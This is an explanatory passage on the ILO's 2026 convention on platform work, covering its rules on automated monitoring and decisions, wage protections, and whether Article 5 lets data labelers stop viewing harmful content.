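The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted the first global treaty on platform work in June 2026. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online and in-person workers, whether or not they are employees. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* includes data work among the jobs the treaty addresses. Countries can exclude limited categories of workers or platforms if applying the treaty to them is seriously difficult.

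The convention would require platforms to tell workers about automated monitoring before they start. Workers could ask for a written explanation of important automated decisions against them, and for a review if they lose pay or their account. The convention has general rules on personal data but no specific ban on processing emotional data. Its minimum-wage guarantee applies only to employees, and governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed.

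Article 5 could give workers a right to stop doing disturbing work. It lets them leave a situation they reasonably believe is an "imminent and serious danger" to their life or health, without "undue consequences". The labor lawyer Valerio De Stefano argues that this should protect online workers from having to keep viewing harmful content (De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*). He assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and platforms may well interpret the article more narrowly. A single graphic video could plausibly count as an imminent danger to someone with PTSD. The article would be harder to apply to harm that builds up over months of labeling, because no single item may seem dangerous enough to refuse.

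The convention is not yet in force. It will take effect 12 months after two countries have ratified it, in June 2027 at the earliest. Because it will bind only countries that ratify it, raters in Nairobi would gain enforceable rights from it only if Kenya does.
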